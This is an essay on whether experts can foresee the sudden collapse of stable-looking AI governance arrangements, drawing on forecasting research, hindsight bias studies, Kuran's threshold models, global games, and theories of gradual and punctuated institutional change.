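# Can experts foresee the sudden breakdown of AI governance arrangements that look stable?

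## What counts as a breakdown, and what counts as foreseeing it

AI governance consists of the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people research, build, deploy and use AI systems, a definition that follows *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review of the field. Most of these rules are only a few years old, yet the people who work under them have to plan as though they will last. An official drafts guidance assuming the statute behind it will still be in force next year. An executive at an AI company schedules a release around the tests the government currently expects. A policy researcher spends two years on an amendment to a rule. If the rule they are relying on then fails within weeks, could any of them have known a month earlier, and what exactly would they have known?

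Much of the evidence comes from political scientists, economists and arms control specialists, who have faced the same problem with governments, currencies and treaties. To use it, one has to define "breakdown" and "foreseeing".

### Arrangements, drift and breakdown

A governance arrangement is a set of laws, institutions, voluntary commitments or shared expectations that limits what actors do. The queue at a bus stop is one, since it settles who boards first even though no law requires it. Arrangements can limit governments as well as companies. If everyone in an industry expects officials to leave product design alone, and they do, a sudden licensing law breaks an arrangement, as the sudden repeal of a law can.

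A breakdown is the loss or reversal of an arrangement's binding force, much faster than the arrangement had been changing before. A treaty that barely changed for thirty years and then lapses over six months has broken down, but another rewrite of a guideline that a company revises every quarter would not count. A change in the text alone is not a breakdown, so repealing a law that nobody has obeyed for decades does not count either. A rule can also break down while its text stays the same, for example if inspections stop. Some abrupt reforms are not breakdowns because the old practice continues under a new name.

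Drift is slow change in what an arrangement does while its formal rules stay the same. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the standard example, the US federal minimum wage. The law does not tie the wage to inflation, so its value falls as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. People who want a lower minimum wage need only block the update. Drift is easy to mistake for stability because the text of the rules doesn't change. AI rules can drift too. Even if it is never amended, a liability law that assigns fault to whoever made a decision will bind less and less as more decisions come from autonomous systems with many contributors.

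Hacker and colleagues distinguish drift from conversion, in which actors redirect a rule to a purpose its makers did not intend. Their example is the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress aimed it at business trusts, but corporations persuaded federal courts to apply it to labour unions. Conversion can be gradual, but it is quick enough to count as a breakdown when a single court ruling reverses what a rule does.

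An arrangement is fragile if a modest shock would be enough to cause its breakdown, and a trigger is the event that sets a breakdown off. When a corroded bridge collapses under a truck, the bridge was fragile and the truck was the trigger. The essayist Nassim Taleb used this image when writing about the Arab uprisings of 2011. According to the notes in Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility*, he thought it foolish to blame the last truck for the collapse and even more foolish to try to predict which truck it would be.

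### Four things a person might foresee

Someone who claims to have foreseen a breakdown may mean that they saw the arrangement was fragile, or that they knew which way it would go, roughly when, or what would set it off. Knowing one of these doesn't mean knowing the others. For example, an engineer who has measured the corrosion on a bridge can know that it will not bear forty tonnes without knowing whether a vehicle that heavy is about to cross it.

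Taleb's advice amounts to studying fragility and giving up on predicting triggers. That seems right for bridges but is probably too strong for governance, because some triggers are scheduled. Officials know years ahead when an election is due or when a temporary law will expire, but they may not know whether the arrangement is weak enough for the event to bring it down. So a person can foresee either the trigger or the fragility without foreseeing the other.

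Forecasters may also recognize that an arrangement is weak but misjudge what will replace it. Suppose AI companies have made a voluntary safety pledge, but some rivals are cutting corners and the public is worried about accidents. The pledge looks weak. It might give way to unrestrained competition, or a legislature might replace it with binding law, and most of the evidence of weakness is the same in both cases. An executive who saw that the pledge was weak but expected the wrong outcome would have spent the year preparing for the opposite of what happened.

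A warning without a date can never turn out wrong, so it is useless as evidence of foresight. Researchers therefore ask for a probability within a fixed period. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about risks over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not at predicting changes to national borders. A good record of predicting the passage of AI bills, for example, is therefore weak evidence of skill at predicting their sudden repeal.

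An example shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose a researcher is 70 percent sure that an arrangement is fragile, sees a 20 percent chance of a large enough shock this year, and thinks a breakdown would have a 60 percent chance of leading to looser rather than stricter control. Ignoring the chance that a sturdy arrangement fails, the probability of a breakdown towards looser control this year is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 8 percent. If that breakdown happens, a critic can cite the 8 percent as proof that the researcher failed to foresee it, even though the researcher judged both the fragility and the direction correctly.

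### How to score a forecast

Judging whether the researcher is any good requires many forecasts, not just one of 8 percent. It starts with the base rate, which is how often a given kind of event happens among comparable cases in a given period. If 4 of 200 comparable arrangements break down in a year, the base rate is 2 percent a year. A false alarm is a warning after which the event does not happen within the stated period. When the base rate is low, even a good warning sign will produce many false alarms.

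A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the things they call 80 percent likely happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Someone who gives the base rate for every case will be calibrated, so a useful forecaster must also tell cases apart, giving a high probability of failure to arrangements that go on to fail and a low one to those that survive. Statisticians call this ability resolution.

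The Brier score rewards both. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives arrangement A a 10 percent chance of breaking down this year and arrangement B a 70 percent chance, and only B breaks down. The squared gaps are (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 and (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, so the score is 0.05. If A had also broken down, its squared gap would have been (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the score 0.45. That is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by answering 50 percent to everything.

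Raw scores mislead when events are rare. In the earlier example, 4 of 200 arrangements break. An expert who gives every arrangement zero chance of breaking scores 4/200, or 0.02, which looks very good even though the expert foresaw none of the breakdowns. Comparing the score with that of someone who always states the base rate reveals the problem. A person who says 2 percent for all 200 arrangements gets 0.0196, which is slightly better than the expert's score.

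A third expert might give a 30 percent chance of breakdown to ten arrangements, three of which break, and half a percent to the remaining 190, one of which breaks. That record scores about 0.0155, a fifth better than the baseline. The forecasts were useful even though seven of the ten arrangements rated most at risk survived the year. An expert who could recognise fragility, without claiming to know the trigger, would have a record roughly like this.

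It can take more than a thousand forecasts of rare events to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones, and AI governance has far fewer than a thousand comparable arrangements with dated predictions. The field's forecasting record can therefore offer some evidence on whether experts can foresee breakdowns, but it is unlikely to settle the question.

### Hindsight and the missing cases

Few scored forecasts are available, and asking people afterwards what they had expected is unreliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only that. Four other groups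 also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and for three of these groups the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been.

Students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 percent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 percent. Across six such sub-experiments, being told that an outcome had happened raised students' estimates of its probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. It multiplied the estimated odds by more when the outcome had seemed less likely, which is a problem for studying breakdowns because they are unlikely almost by definition. Students also judged the same evidence differently depending on the outcome they believed. In one version, those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of a line about British officers learning caution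 only after sharp reverses at 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11.

Later results are mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication from 2021, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. Findings also differ on how well people can correct for the bias. Fischhoff concluded that people were largely unaware of how knowing the outcome had affected their judgment. In a newer experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first answered with hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of 58.85 percent. When they were then told to judge as if in foresight, the average fell to 49.22 percent, a drop about as large as the classic bias. Perhaps people can set an outcome aside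 when asked. Interviewers rarely ask, so it is safer to count only what experts wrote down, with a date, before the event.

The choice of cases can also mislead, even when the records are dated. Historians study breakdowns but mostly pass over arrangements that became unstable and survived. *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get* (Geddes, 1990) shows how such selection can distort a theory. Theda Skocpol had studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that military defeat or foreign threat had contributed to virtually every revolutionary crisis. Geddes, a political scientist, looked at Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol's theory required, and counted every case in which one of them lost a war and also suffered invasion or lost territory. Of eight such defeats, only Bolivia's in 1935 was followed by a revolution within twenty years,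 in 1952. Two more revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without a defeat in the preceding twenty years.

A forecaster who treated defeat as a sign of coming revolution would therefore have raised seven false alarms for one correct forecast. The countries were not a random sample, the measure of threat was crude, and Geddes claimed only to have cast doubt on the theory. Despite these limits, the test shows why forecasters need to study survivors as well as collapses. Even if every collapsed arrangement had suffered public criticism and quarrels among its backers, we would know little about whether these troubles predict collapse until somebody counted the arrangements that had them and survived.

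A study's end date can mislead in the same way. The economist Albert Hirschman's history of Chilean inflation ended in 1961. The annual rate had fallen from 84 percent in 1955 to 5 percent in 1960 and 10 percent in 1961, and Hirschman suggested that the country was learning to control it. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. Anyone who calls an AI rule settled because the past two years were quiet is likewise relying on a few recent data points.

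### The parts of AI governance

AI governance arrangements vary widely in how hard they are to undo. The EU AI Act is a statute that can be changed only if the European Commission proposes it and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree. US state laws stand until the state legislature repeals them, a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. A US president can revoke an executive order with a signature. Governments can redirect or close their institutes for testing frontier models (those among the most capable in existence at the time) through a ministerial or budget decision, unless a statute protects them. A company can rewrite its published safety policy at any time, unless a law or contract holds it to the old one, and a signatory to a voluntary pledge can stop keeping it, with some damage to its reputation. Legal difficulty is only a rough guide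 to fragility, though, because even a statute that is hard to repeal may lose its force if regulators stop enforcing it.

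## Theories of why stable-looking arrangements fail suddenly

Several schools of social science have tried to explain how an arrangement can hold for decades and then fail in weeks. They disagree over how much a careful observer could have seen beforehand. The economist Timur Kuran thinks people hide the information a forecaster would need most. Game theorists trace sudden failure to what people believe about one another. Other scholars describe weaknesses that build up visibly. One influential school thinks sudden failure gets too much attention, because most institutions change slowly.

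### Hidden preferences and thresholds

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, set out to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone, including their leaders, yet look inevitable a few years later. Kuran starts from the observation that people who come to dislike their government tend to keep quiet while the opposition looks weak, and that their silence keeps the opposition looking weak. Four years before the Iranian revolution, for example, the Shah founded a new political party and most politically important Iranians hurried to join. Many resented having to, but this became widely known only after the Shah had fallen. Kuran calls it preference falsification when social or political pressure leads people to express views in public that they do not hold in private.

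In the model, a government and an opposition have fixed, opposite programmes. Each citizen has a private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is what they let others see. Private preferences lie on a scale x from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's), but in public everyone backs one side or the other. Citizens care about their reputation. Each side's supporters give one another company, support and a sense of importance, so citizens gain more from joining a larger side. Citizens also care about their integrity, so they find it unpleasant to misrepresent what they believe, which is called preference falsification. The further their public preference is from their private one, the more unpleasant it is.

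If a citizen expects a share S of the population to back the opposition, the payoffs are:

- Backing the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)
- Backing the opposition: F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the reputational rewards on the two sides, and N is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the reward for loyalty falls and the reward for opposition grows, until at some value of S the citizen switches to opposition. That value is the citizen's threshold, the share of others who must act before the citizen will.

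Suppose each side's reward equals its share of support and N(x) equals x. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the threshold S = 1 − x. A citizen with a private preference of 0.8 switches once 20 percent of the population has, and one at 0.5 switches once half has. If the government adds 0.2 to the reward for loyalty, everyone's threshold rises by 10 percentage points, then falls back if the government later withdraws the extra reward.

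One person's support is too small to decide which government prevails, so citizens in the model take the outcome as given. They choose whom to support based on their own reputation and conscience, not on which government would be better for the country.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and illustrated it with a society of ten people. The top row of this table shows their thresholds, in percent, and the bottom row shows those of a society that differs in one threshold.

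| Thresholds | Opposition at rest | After the second person's threshold falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% | 20% |

At first each society has one open opponent, the person with a threshold of 0. The second person will join only when 20 percent of the society is in open opposition, and only 10 percent is, so no one else joins. Now suppose that the second person has a bad encounter with an official and becomes willing to join at 10 percent. In the top society this brings the opposition to 20 percent, which is enough for the third person, who brings it to 30 percent, which is enough for the fourth. This continues until nine of the ten have joined. The last person has a threshold of 100 percent and never joins, because the other nine make up only 90 percent. In the bottom society the third person needs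 30 percent and sees only 20, so the opposition stops growing at two people.

The average threshold is 47 in one society and 48 in the other. A researcher who measured average discontent very accurately would still rate them about equally stable.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already worked out this arithmetic for riots in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the share of the group they would have to see join before they joined too. Instigators have a threshold of 0 percent, and respectable people with a lot to lose might have one of 80 or 90. Granovetter imagined a crowd of a hundred with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and soon all hundred are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, one person breaks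 a window and the other 99 look on. A newspaper would describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

Kuran added an account of where thresholds come from and why they are hard to see. He also proposed a measure of a quiet society's capacity for upheaval, which he called revolutionary potential. It is the shift in public support that a revolution would bring, minus the jump in expectations needed to start it, divided by the largest shift possible. Kuran compares three societies in which the opposition has no public support. In the first, no jump in expectations would start a revolution, so the potential is 0. In the second, if people came to expect that more than half the population backed the opposition, its support would climb to 80 percent, which gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. In the third, an expectation of just over 20 percent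 would carry support to 100 percent, which gives 0.8. The measure is close to a formula for fragility, and an observer who only counted open opponents could not tell the three societies apart, because there are none in any of them.

Even a fairly large visible opposition may be a poor guide to how close a society is to breakdown. Duck of Minerva's *Tunisia… Egypt… Yemen…* (2011) quotes the political scientist Josh Tucker, who described a variant during the Arab uprisings in which nobody is willing to protest first, but one person would follow a single protester, another would follow two, and so on. Such a society is silent until an accident puts somebody on the street, and then everyone protests. It is much closer to breakdown than the society in the table where open opposition settles at 20 percent.

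In the 1989 model, a bandwagon could start if people suddenly learned how many others share their views, or if the rewards and punishments changed. Growing private discontent can make a society more prone to revolution but cannot start one by itself, because even the angriest citizens will not move first. Kuran cites a study by David Snyder and Charles Tilly that found no correlation between hardship and collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960. The model's conclusion about discontent depends on nobody being willing to act alone. In the ten-person society, one person is willing, so a change in private views is enough to start a revolution.

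The change in rewards often comes from the government. Kuran quotes the nineteenth-century writer Alexis de Tocqueville, who thought the most dangerous moment for a bad government was when it began to reform. Easing repression lowers everybody's threshold at once and lets people find out what others think. A popular concession can therefore trigger a collapse, and a warning system that looks for worsening conditions may miss it.

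#### Is surprise inevitable?

Kuran concluded in *Now out of Never* that revolutions will keep surprising the world. He wrote in a later article that a theory would refute this conclusion if it accurately predicted future revolutions, including when they would happen.

He argues that people hide their views and that the outcome is so sensitive to the spread of thresholds that a tiny difference decides it. If only the first claim were true, better surveys would solve the problem.

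Surveys can reveal some of the views that people hide in public. Governments that punished dissent sometimes polled it in secret. *Now out of Never* cites surveys of how people in five communist countries would vote if they could, figures from a youth research institute in Leipzig, and a Czechoslovak government bulletin on public opinion that told poll-takers not to show it even to their friends. Researchers today can use anonymous questionnaires and indirect questioning. A forecaster with such data would have a better idea of which quiet societies were fragile than one who watched only public behaviour.

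But people's private preferences don't reveal their thresholds. If each person in Kuran's table stood for a tenth of a country, a survey of a thousand people could distinguish the two societies, since 30 percent of the population has a threshold of 20 or less in one and 20 percent in the other. This would work only if respondents knew their thresholds and reported them honestly, and people who have never faced the choice may not know theirs. In Granovetter's crowd the difference is one person in a hundred, which would be hard to detect with a survey of that size. The reply to Kuran therefore seems right about fragility but much weaker about timing.

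Kuran allows for some foresight. He argues that successful revolutionary leaders are unusually good at sensing hidden discontent, much as an entrepreneur can sense a market without knowing the demand curve. But even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution, privately doubted that the Shah would fall. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran suggested that private conversation also gives clues. People who hear the same opinion at more and more dinner parties can tell that something is shifting, but not which event will bring it into the open. Kuran pointed out that dozens of people had set themselves on fire in protest before a Tunisian street vendor, Mohamed Bouazizi, did so and set off the Arab uprisings. Anyone who treated each of those acts as the trigger would have raised dozens of false alarms.

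The model is also of limited help in predicting what follows a breakdown. It has only two sides, so a breakdown can go only one way, but people who agree that the present arrangement is bad may disagree about everything else. The crowds who brought down the Shah included clerics, communists, industrialists and Westernized intellectuals, many of whom had a lot to lose from the theocracy that followed. Fear of public opinion can then lead people to hide their dislike of the new order instead, so the new arrangement may be no sturdier than the one it replaced.

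After a breakdown, people who kept quiet have an incentive to say they had opposed the old order for years. Kuran thinks this is one reason revolutions look inevitable in retrospect. Historians who collect this biased testimony are also subject to the hindsight bias that Fischhoff found in individuals.

The same thing can happen outside dictatorships. Mounk applies the idea to American journalism during the COVID-19 pandemic. Mainstream publications dismissed the theory that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Dissenters risked ridicule, and Facebook and YouTube removed some senior scientists who argued for the theory. Then *New York* magazine ran a long article taking it seriously, and several other publications followed within weeks. The example is suggestive, but evidence about the virus was also accumulating, so it is hard to say how much of the change was a release of hidden views.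 After Donald Trump's election in 2016, Kuran wrote that American opinion might undergo a cascade to the right. Mounk reminded him of this warning in the interview, by which time no such cascade had happened. The warning is hard to score because it had no date or probability attached, but it suggests that knowing the mechanism does not make it easy to see where it will operate.

The threshold arithmetic can apply even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose ten AI companies have promised to test their models before release, and each sincerely wants to keep the promise but will drop it once enough rivals have. With the thresholds in Kuran's table, one impatient company could end testing at nine of the ten. In this case, a company could make the outcome more predictable by stating in its safety policy what rivals would have to do before it relaxed its own rules.

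### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

In Kuran's model, citizens ignore how their own choices affect the outcome. In a coordination game of regime change, people gain if they join a successful attack on the arrangement and lose if they join a failed one, so they care a great deal about whether it will succeed. The standard example is a currency whose exchange rate a central bank has promised to defend. A trader who bets against the currency profits if the bank gives up and pays for the bet if the bank holds on. The bank gives up when enough traders bet against the currency.

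The arrangement has strength θ, the share of traders who must attack to bring it down. Attacking costs c, and success pays 1. Suppose θ is 0.6 and c is 0.3, and everybody knows both. A trader who expects all the others to attack will attack too, for a net gain of 0.7. A trader who expects none to attack will stay out, to avoid losing 0.3. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, so the theory allows two outcomes under identical conditions, and a forecaster cannot use it to tell which will occur.

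Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin changed this in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998), using Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's method of global games. They assumed that each trader has a slightly different private estimate of the arrangement's strength. Even if the differences are tiny, traders can no longer be sure what others think, or what others think they think. A trader who is certain that the arrangement is weak enough to fall may still not attack it, for fear that others are less certain.

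Traders attack if their estimate of the bank's strength is below some cut-off. If private estimates are very accurate, a trader whose estimate falls exactly on the cut-off knows the bank's strength almost perfectly but can't tell whether most other estimates are slightly higher or slightly lower. To this trader, any share of attackers, from nobody to everybody, seems equally likely. At the cut-off strength, θ*, the attack succeeds if at least a share θ* of the traders join, so the trader puts the probability of success at 1 − θ*. This trader must be indifferent between attacking and waiting, which requires 1 − θ* = c, or θ* = 1 − c.

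With c at 0.3, the cut-off is 0.7, so an arrangement with a strength of 0.6 falls. If the cost of attacking rises to 0.5, the cut-off drops to 0.5 and the same arrangement survives. In each case there is only one outcome, which an outsider who knew the strength and the cost could in principle predict. Near the cut-off, however, a small change in either one moves the share of people who attack from almost none to almost all. The ten-person society showed the same extreme sensitivity, but here it arises without anyone pretending.

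#### What a public signal does

Public information can undo the result. A trader can learn about the bank from a private hint, but a public announcement also reveals what every other trader has just heard. George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan gave the exact condition for a standard version of the game in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (2007). There is a single outcome only if β is at least α²/(2π), where α is the precision of public information, β is the precision of each person's private information, and precision is one divided by the variance. Doubling the precision of public information therefore quadruples the minimum private precision needed for a single outcome. When the condition fails, more than one outcome is possible, and something that merely focuses attention may decide which one occurs.

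Suppose every lawyer at a regulator privately suspects that a rule would not survive a court challenge. Each keeps enforcing it because the others do. Then a judge, hearing a case about something else, says in open court that the rule would probably not survive. The lawyers have learned almost nothing about the law, but each now knows that all the others have heard the remark, and the companies they regulate know this too. Enforcement might collapse that week. A forecaster who considered only how much new information the judge had provided would miss that risk.

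The defender's own behaviour can also signal its strength. *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006), an earlier paper by the same three economists, models a policymaker who can take costly action against an attack, such as raising interest rates. Traders infer the policymaker's strength from this action, which makes several outcomes possible again even where private information alone would have produced only one. The policymaker can end up having to take whatever measure the market expects.

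Experiments suggest that theorists may overstate the importance of the difference between public and private information. Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels had people play such a game for *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Players behaved much the same whether they saw the same number or slightly different ones, and mostly settled on cut-offs in both cases. When costs and rewards changed, the cut-offs moved in the direction the theory predicts, which supports its account of what weakens an arrangement.

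#### What survival reveals

In Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's 2007 model, people can attack an arrangement repeatedly and learn as they go. If the arrangement survives an attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest they had thought possible, and a second attack becomes less attractive until new information arrives. Periods when no attack is possible can alternate with periods when a large attack may occur, even though the arrangement's strength has not changed. That strength may determine whether the arrangement eventually falls, but not when it falls or how many attacks come first.

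An arrangement's survival is better evidence of its strength if it has survived bad conditions. The political scientist Tom Pepinsky describes a related model in which two investors decide whether to sell an asset, each uncertain how much risk the other can bear. An investor who holds on in bad conditions shows that they can bear a lot of risk, but holding on in good conditions shows very little. The model therefore predicts that the better things look now, the less anyone knows about the chance of a future crisis, and Pepinsky and coauthors found this pattern in data on financial crises. By the same reasoning, if companies have kept an AI agreement only while it required no sacrifice, there is little evidence that the agreement is strong.

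The speed of a shock can matter as much as its size. Correa, Nandong and Shadmehr model protest when grievances are usually small but occasionally enormous. In their model, one large, sudden increase in grievances is far more effective at bringing people out to protest than a series of small increases that add up to the same total. This is probably because people whose situation suddenly gets much worse will guess that the same has happened to others, while people whose situation gets slightly worse may put it down to bad luck. If the model is right, adding up complaints over a decade would exaggerate the danger from slow deterioration and understate the danger from a single scandal.

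Measurable conditions might also predict breakdown in some places and not in others. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a small revolutionary group that uses violence to persuade the public that hostility to the government is widespread. The model has one equilibrium in which revolution is possible and another in which it is not, and structural conditions affect how many people mobilize only in the first. A researcher who pooled countries of both kinds would therefore find a weak relationship between conditions and revolution, even if it was strong in half of them.

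In a coordination game, anyone who can estimate how many actors must defect to break an arrangement, and what they would lose by defecting, can tell in advance whether it is fragile. For some AI arrangements, this is easier than measuring the private opinions of a nation. Coordination games also narrow the possible triggers to events that everyone sees and knows that others see, such as court rulings and published test results. Officials often know the dates of such events well in advance. Beyond that, the games give little help in predicting when an arrangement will break down. They describe only an attack on the existing arrangement, not what replaces it.

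### Institutions that undermine themselves

The theories so far take the arrangement's strength as given. Avner Greif, an economic historian, and David Laitin, a political scientist, asked where it comes from in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change* (2004). In their account, an institution is self-enforcing when each person finds it best to follow the rules, given that others do. This depends on background conditions, such as how rich or well armed the parties are. People treat these conditions as fixed when they decide how to behave, but over many years the institution itself may change them. Greif and Laitin call such conditions quasi-parameters.

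An institution reinforces itself if it changes conditions so that people would follow its rules in a wider range of circumstances than before, and undermines itself if it narrows that range. Behaviour may look the same in either case for a very long time.

A simple inspection regime shows why compliance can collapse suddenly. A company would gain 5 by breaking a rule but expects to lose 10 if it does, so it complies. Because every company complies, inspectors find nothing, and the legislature cuts their budget each year, which lowers the expected loss from cheating by 1. After four years the expected loss is 6, and the company still complies. After six years it is 4, and the company stops complying, as does every other company in the same position. Anyone could have seen the risk growing in the inspectors' budget, but not in the compliance record.

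Greif and Laitin's main historical comparison is between medieval Genoa and Venice. In Genoa, powerful clans kept the peace partly because each could deter the others, and partly because Emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened them all. When that threat faded in the 1160s, the clans went to war. From 1194 the city hired an outsider, the podestà, to govern for a limited term with his own soldiers. He could keep order by siding against any clan that attacked another. This held the clans in balance but gave them reason to stay organized and armed in case the balance failed, and their rivalry eventually overwhelmed the system. Venice adopted rules that reduced what a clan could gain by acting as a clan. Venetians therefore had less and less reason to organize by clan, and the city's institutions became easier to sustain.

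This theory is the most useful one here for forecasters. They can use it to see that an arrangement is fragile and, if the erosion is steady, to estimate roughly when it will fail. In the inspection example, someone who knew the three numbers could have predicted that the breakdown would come in the sixth year. Forecasters can also identify a trigger in advance, since any event that removes an outside threat will test an arrangement that depends on that threat. The direction of change is less certain, because a legislature alarmed by the cheating may tighten control again.

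It is hard to know in advance which condition matters. A Genoese in 1150 could have worried about trade, the harvest, the Pope or the size of the navy. Greif and Laitin identify the balance between the clans as the crucial condition, but they have several centuries of hindsight. Many institutions also change their own background conditions in several ways at once, and some of those changes strengthen them. Unless an analyst specifies beforehand the crucial condition and the level at which the arrangement will fail, the theory explains breakdowns much better than it predicts them.

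### Long stability and bursts of attention

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two political scientists, found a similar mixture of calm and upheaval in ordinary American policymaking. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) borrowed the term punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, where it describes long periods of little change broken by short ones of rapid change. They attribute this pattern to limited attention, since a legislature can seriously consider only a few subjects at a time and leaves the rest to specialists. A small group of officials, legislators and companies may then control a policy for decades, protected by the policy's favourable public image. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly.

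A policy monopoly breaks down when critics change how people see the policy and take their case to another institution. If one committee will not listen, they try another committee, a court or a state government. New participants attract news coverage, which attracts more participants. Complaints that the specialists had handled for years without major change now reinforce one another.

US civilian nuclear power is their best-known case. In the 1950s a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated the industry, and a friendly congressional committee oversaw it. Press coverage was mostly favourable. By the late 1960s coverage had turned negative, and opponents were challenging the industry through licensing hearings, the courts and other congressional committees. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the committee in 1977. Utilities had almost stopped ordering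 reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, although many people remember the accident as the cause. An analyst who had tracked news coverage and congressional hearings would have seen the change coming before the accident.

One case cannot show that policy generally moves this way, so Jones, Baumgartner and their colleagues studied government budgets, where they could measure thousands of changes on one scale. If officials adjusted spending in proportion to a stream of independent pieces of news, the yearly percentage changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Instead, far more changes are close to zero or very large than in a bell curve, and fewer are moderate.

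The usual measure is kurtosis, which is high when extreme values contribute a large part of the variation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the figure for budget changes is far higher. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), by Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, found the same pattern in national and local budgets across several Western democracies, both presidential and parliamentary. In most of the countries, cuts were more abrupt than increases. Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen had earlier compared stages of American politics in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (2003). Changes were more extreme at stages where it was harder to act, such as budgeting, than at easier ones, such as introducing a bill. They attributed this to friction, meaning that rules that make action difficult hold back small adjustments until enough pressure builds to force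 a large one. If this applies to AI rules, a law that needs the consent of several institutions should change less often, but by more, than a safety policy that a company can rewrite at will.

The budget evidence is strong on the shape of the distribution of spending changes but weaker on its cause. Suppose that annual changes in spending follow a bell curve for every programme, with a standard deviation of 2 percent for 90 percent of programmes and 20 percent for the rest. The pooled changes would have a kurtosis of about 25 because some programmes were always more volatile than others, even though none had a long calm broken by a burst. Long records of single programmes would better distinguish between these two explanations, but fifty annual budgets yield only forty-nine changes. A large change in spending also need not be a breakdown, since the rules that govern the programme may bind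 as before.

Whatever the cause, the shape of the distribution affects base rates. A change of at least five standard deviations in either direction should happen about once in 1.7 million observations on a bell curve, but about once in a hundred in the mixture just described. A forecaster who assumes a bell curve and estimates the chance of upheaval from the usual year-to-year variation will put it far too low.

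In individual cases, experts can use the theory to partly foresee the direction of change from the tone of public discussion, and an arrangement's fragility from the number of new institutions taking up the subject. The theory is little help in predicting the trigger or the date. The date is hard to predict because attention to many subjects rises and then fades without any change in policy, and a study of famous reversals will not include those cases.

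### The case for gradual change

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen think this emphasis on rupture is misplaced. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), a volume they edited on the institutions of rich capitalist countries, they objected to a common assumption among scholars that small changes merely help an institution survive and that real transformation takes a shock. They separated the speed of change from its result. Sudden change may replace an institution, but the institution may also survive or return afterward. Slow change may be routine adaptation or add up to transformation. A rule that loses 3 percent of its remaining effect every year loses half its effect in about 23 years, though there may be no year in which anyone would say it broke down.

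Thelen's *How Institutions Evolve* (2004) traces the history of the German system of vocational training. In 1897 the government passed a law that strengthened the independent craftsmen who trained apprentices, partly because it saw them as a counterweight to the socialist labour movement. The system outlasted the empire, the Weimar Republic, Nazi rule and military defeat. By the late twentieth century the unions helped run it and were among its strongest supporters. Observers who looked for this change only at the great political ruptures would have missed most of it.

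*Beyond Continuity* lists five ways in which such change happens. Two are the drift and conversion that Hacker, Pierson and Thelen later examined more closely. In displacement, a once-marginal practice spreads until it replaces the dominant one. In layering, reformers who cannot remove an old rule add a new one beside it, such as a private pension beside a public one, and the new one slowly outgrows the old. In exhaustion, people follow the rules in ways that use up what the institution depends on. The volume's example is German early retirement, which firms and unions used to shed older workers at public expense until the cost became hard to bear.

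James Mahoney and Thelen later tried to say which kind of change to expect. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) they ask whether opponents can block a formal amendment and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule:

| | Little freedom in applying the rule | Much freedom in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can block amendment | Layering | Drift |
| Opponents cannot easily block amendment | Displacement | Conversion |

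An analyst can apply this to a new AI law on the day it passes. If the law is hard to amend and lets enforcers interpret terms such as "reasonable testing", the analyst would predict drift and watch enforcement and guidance more closely than proposals for repeal.

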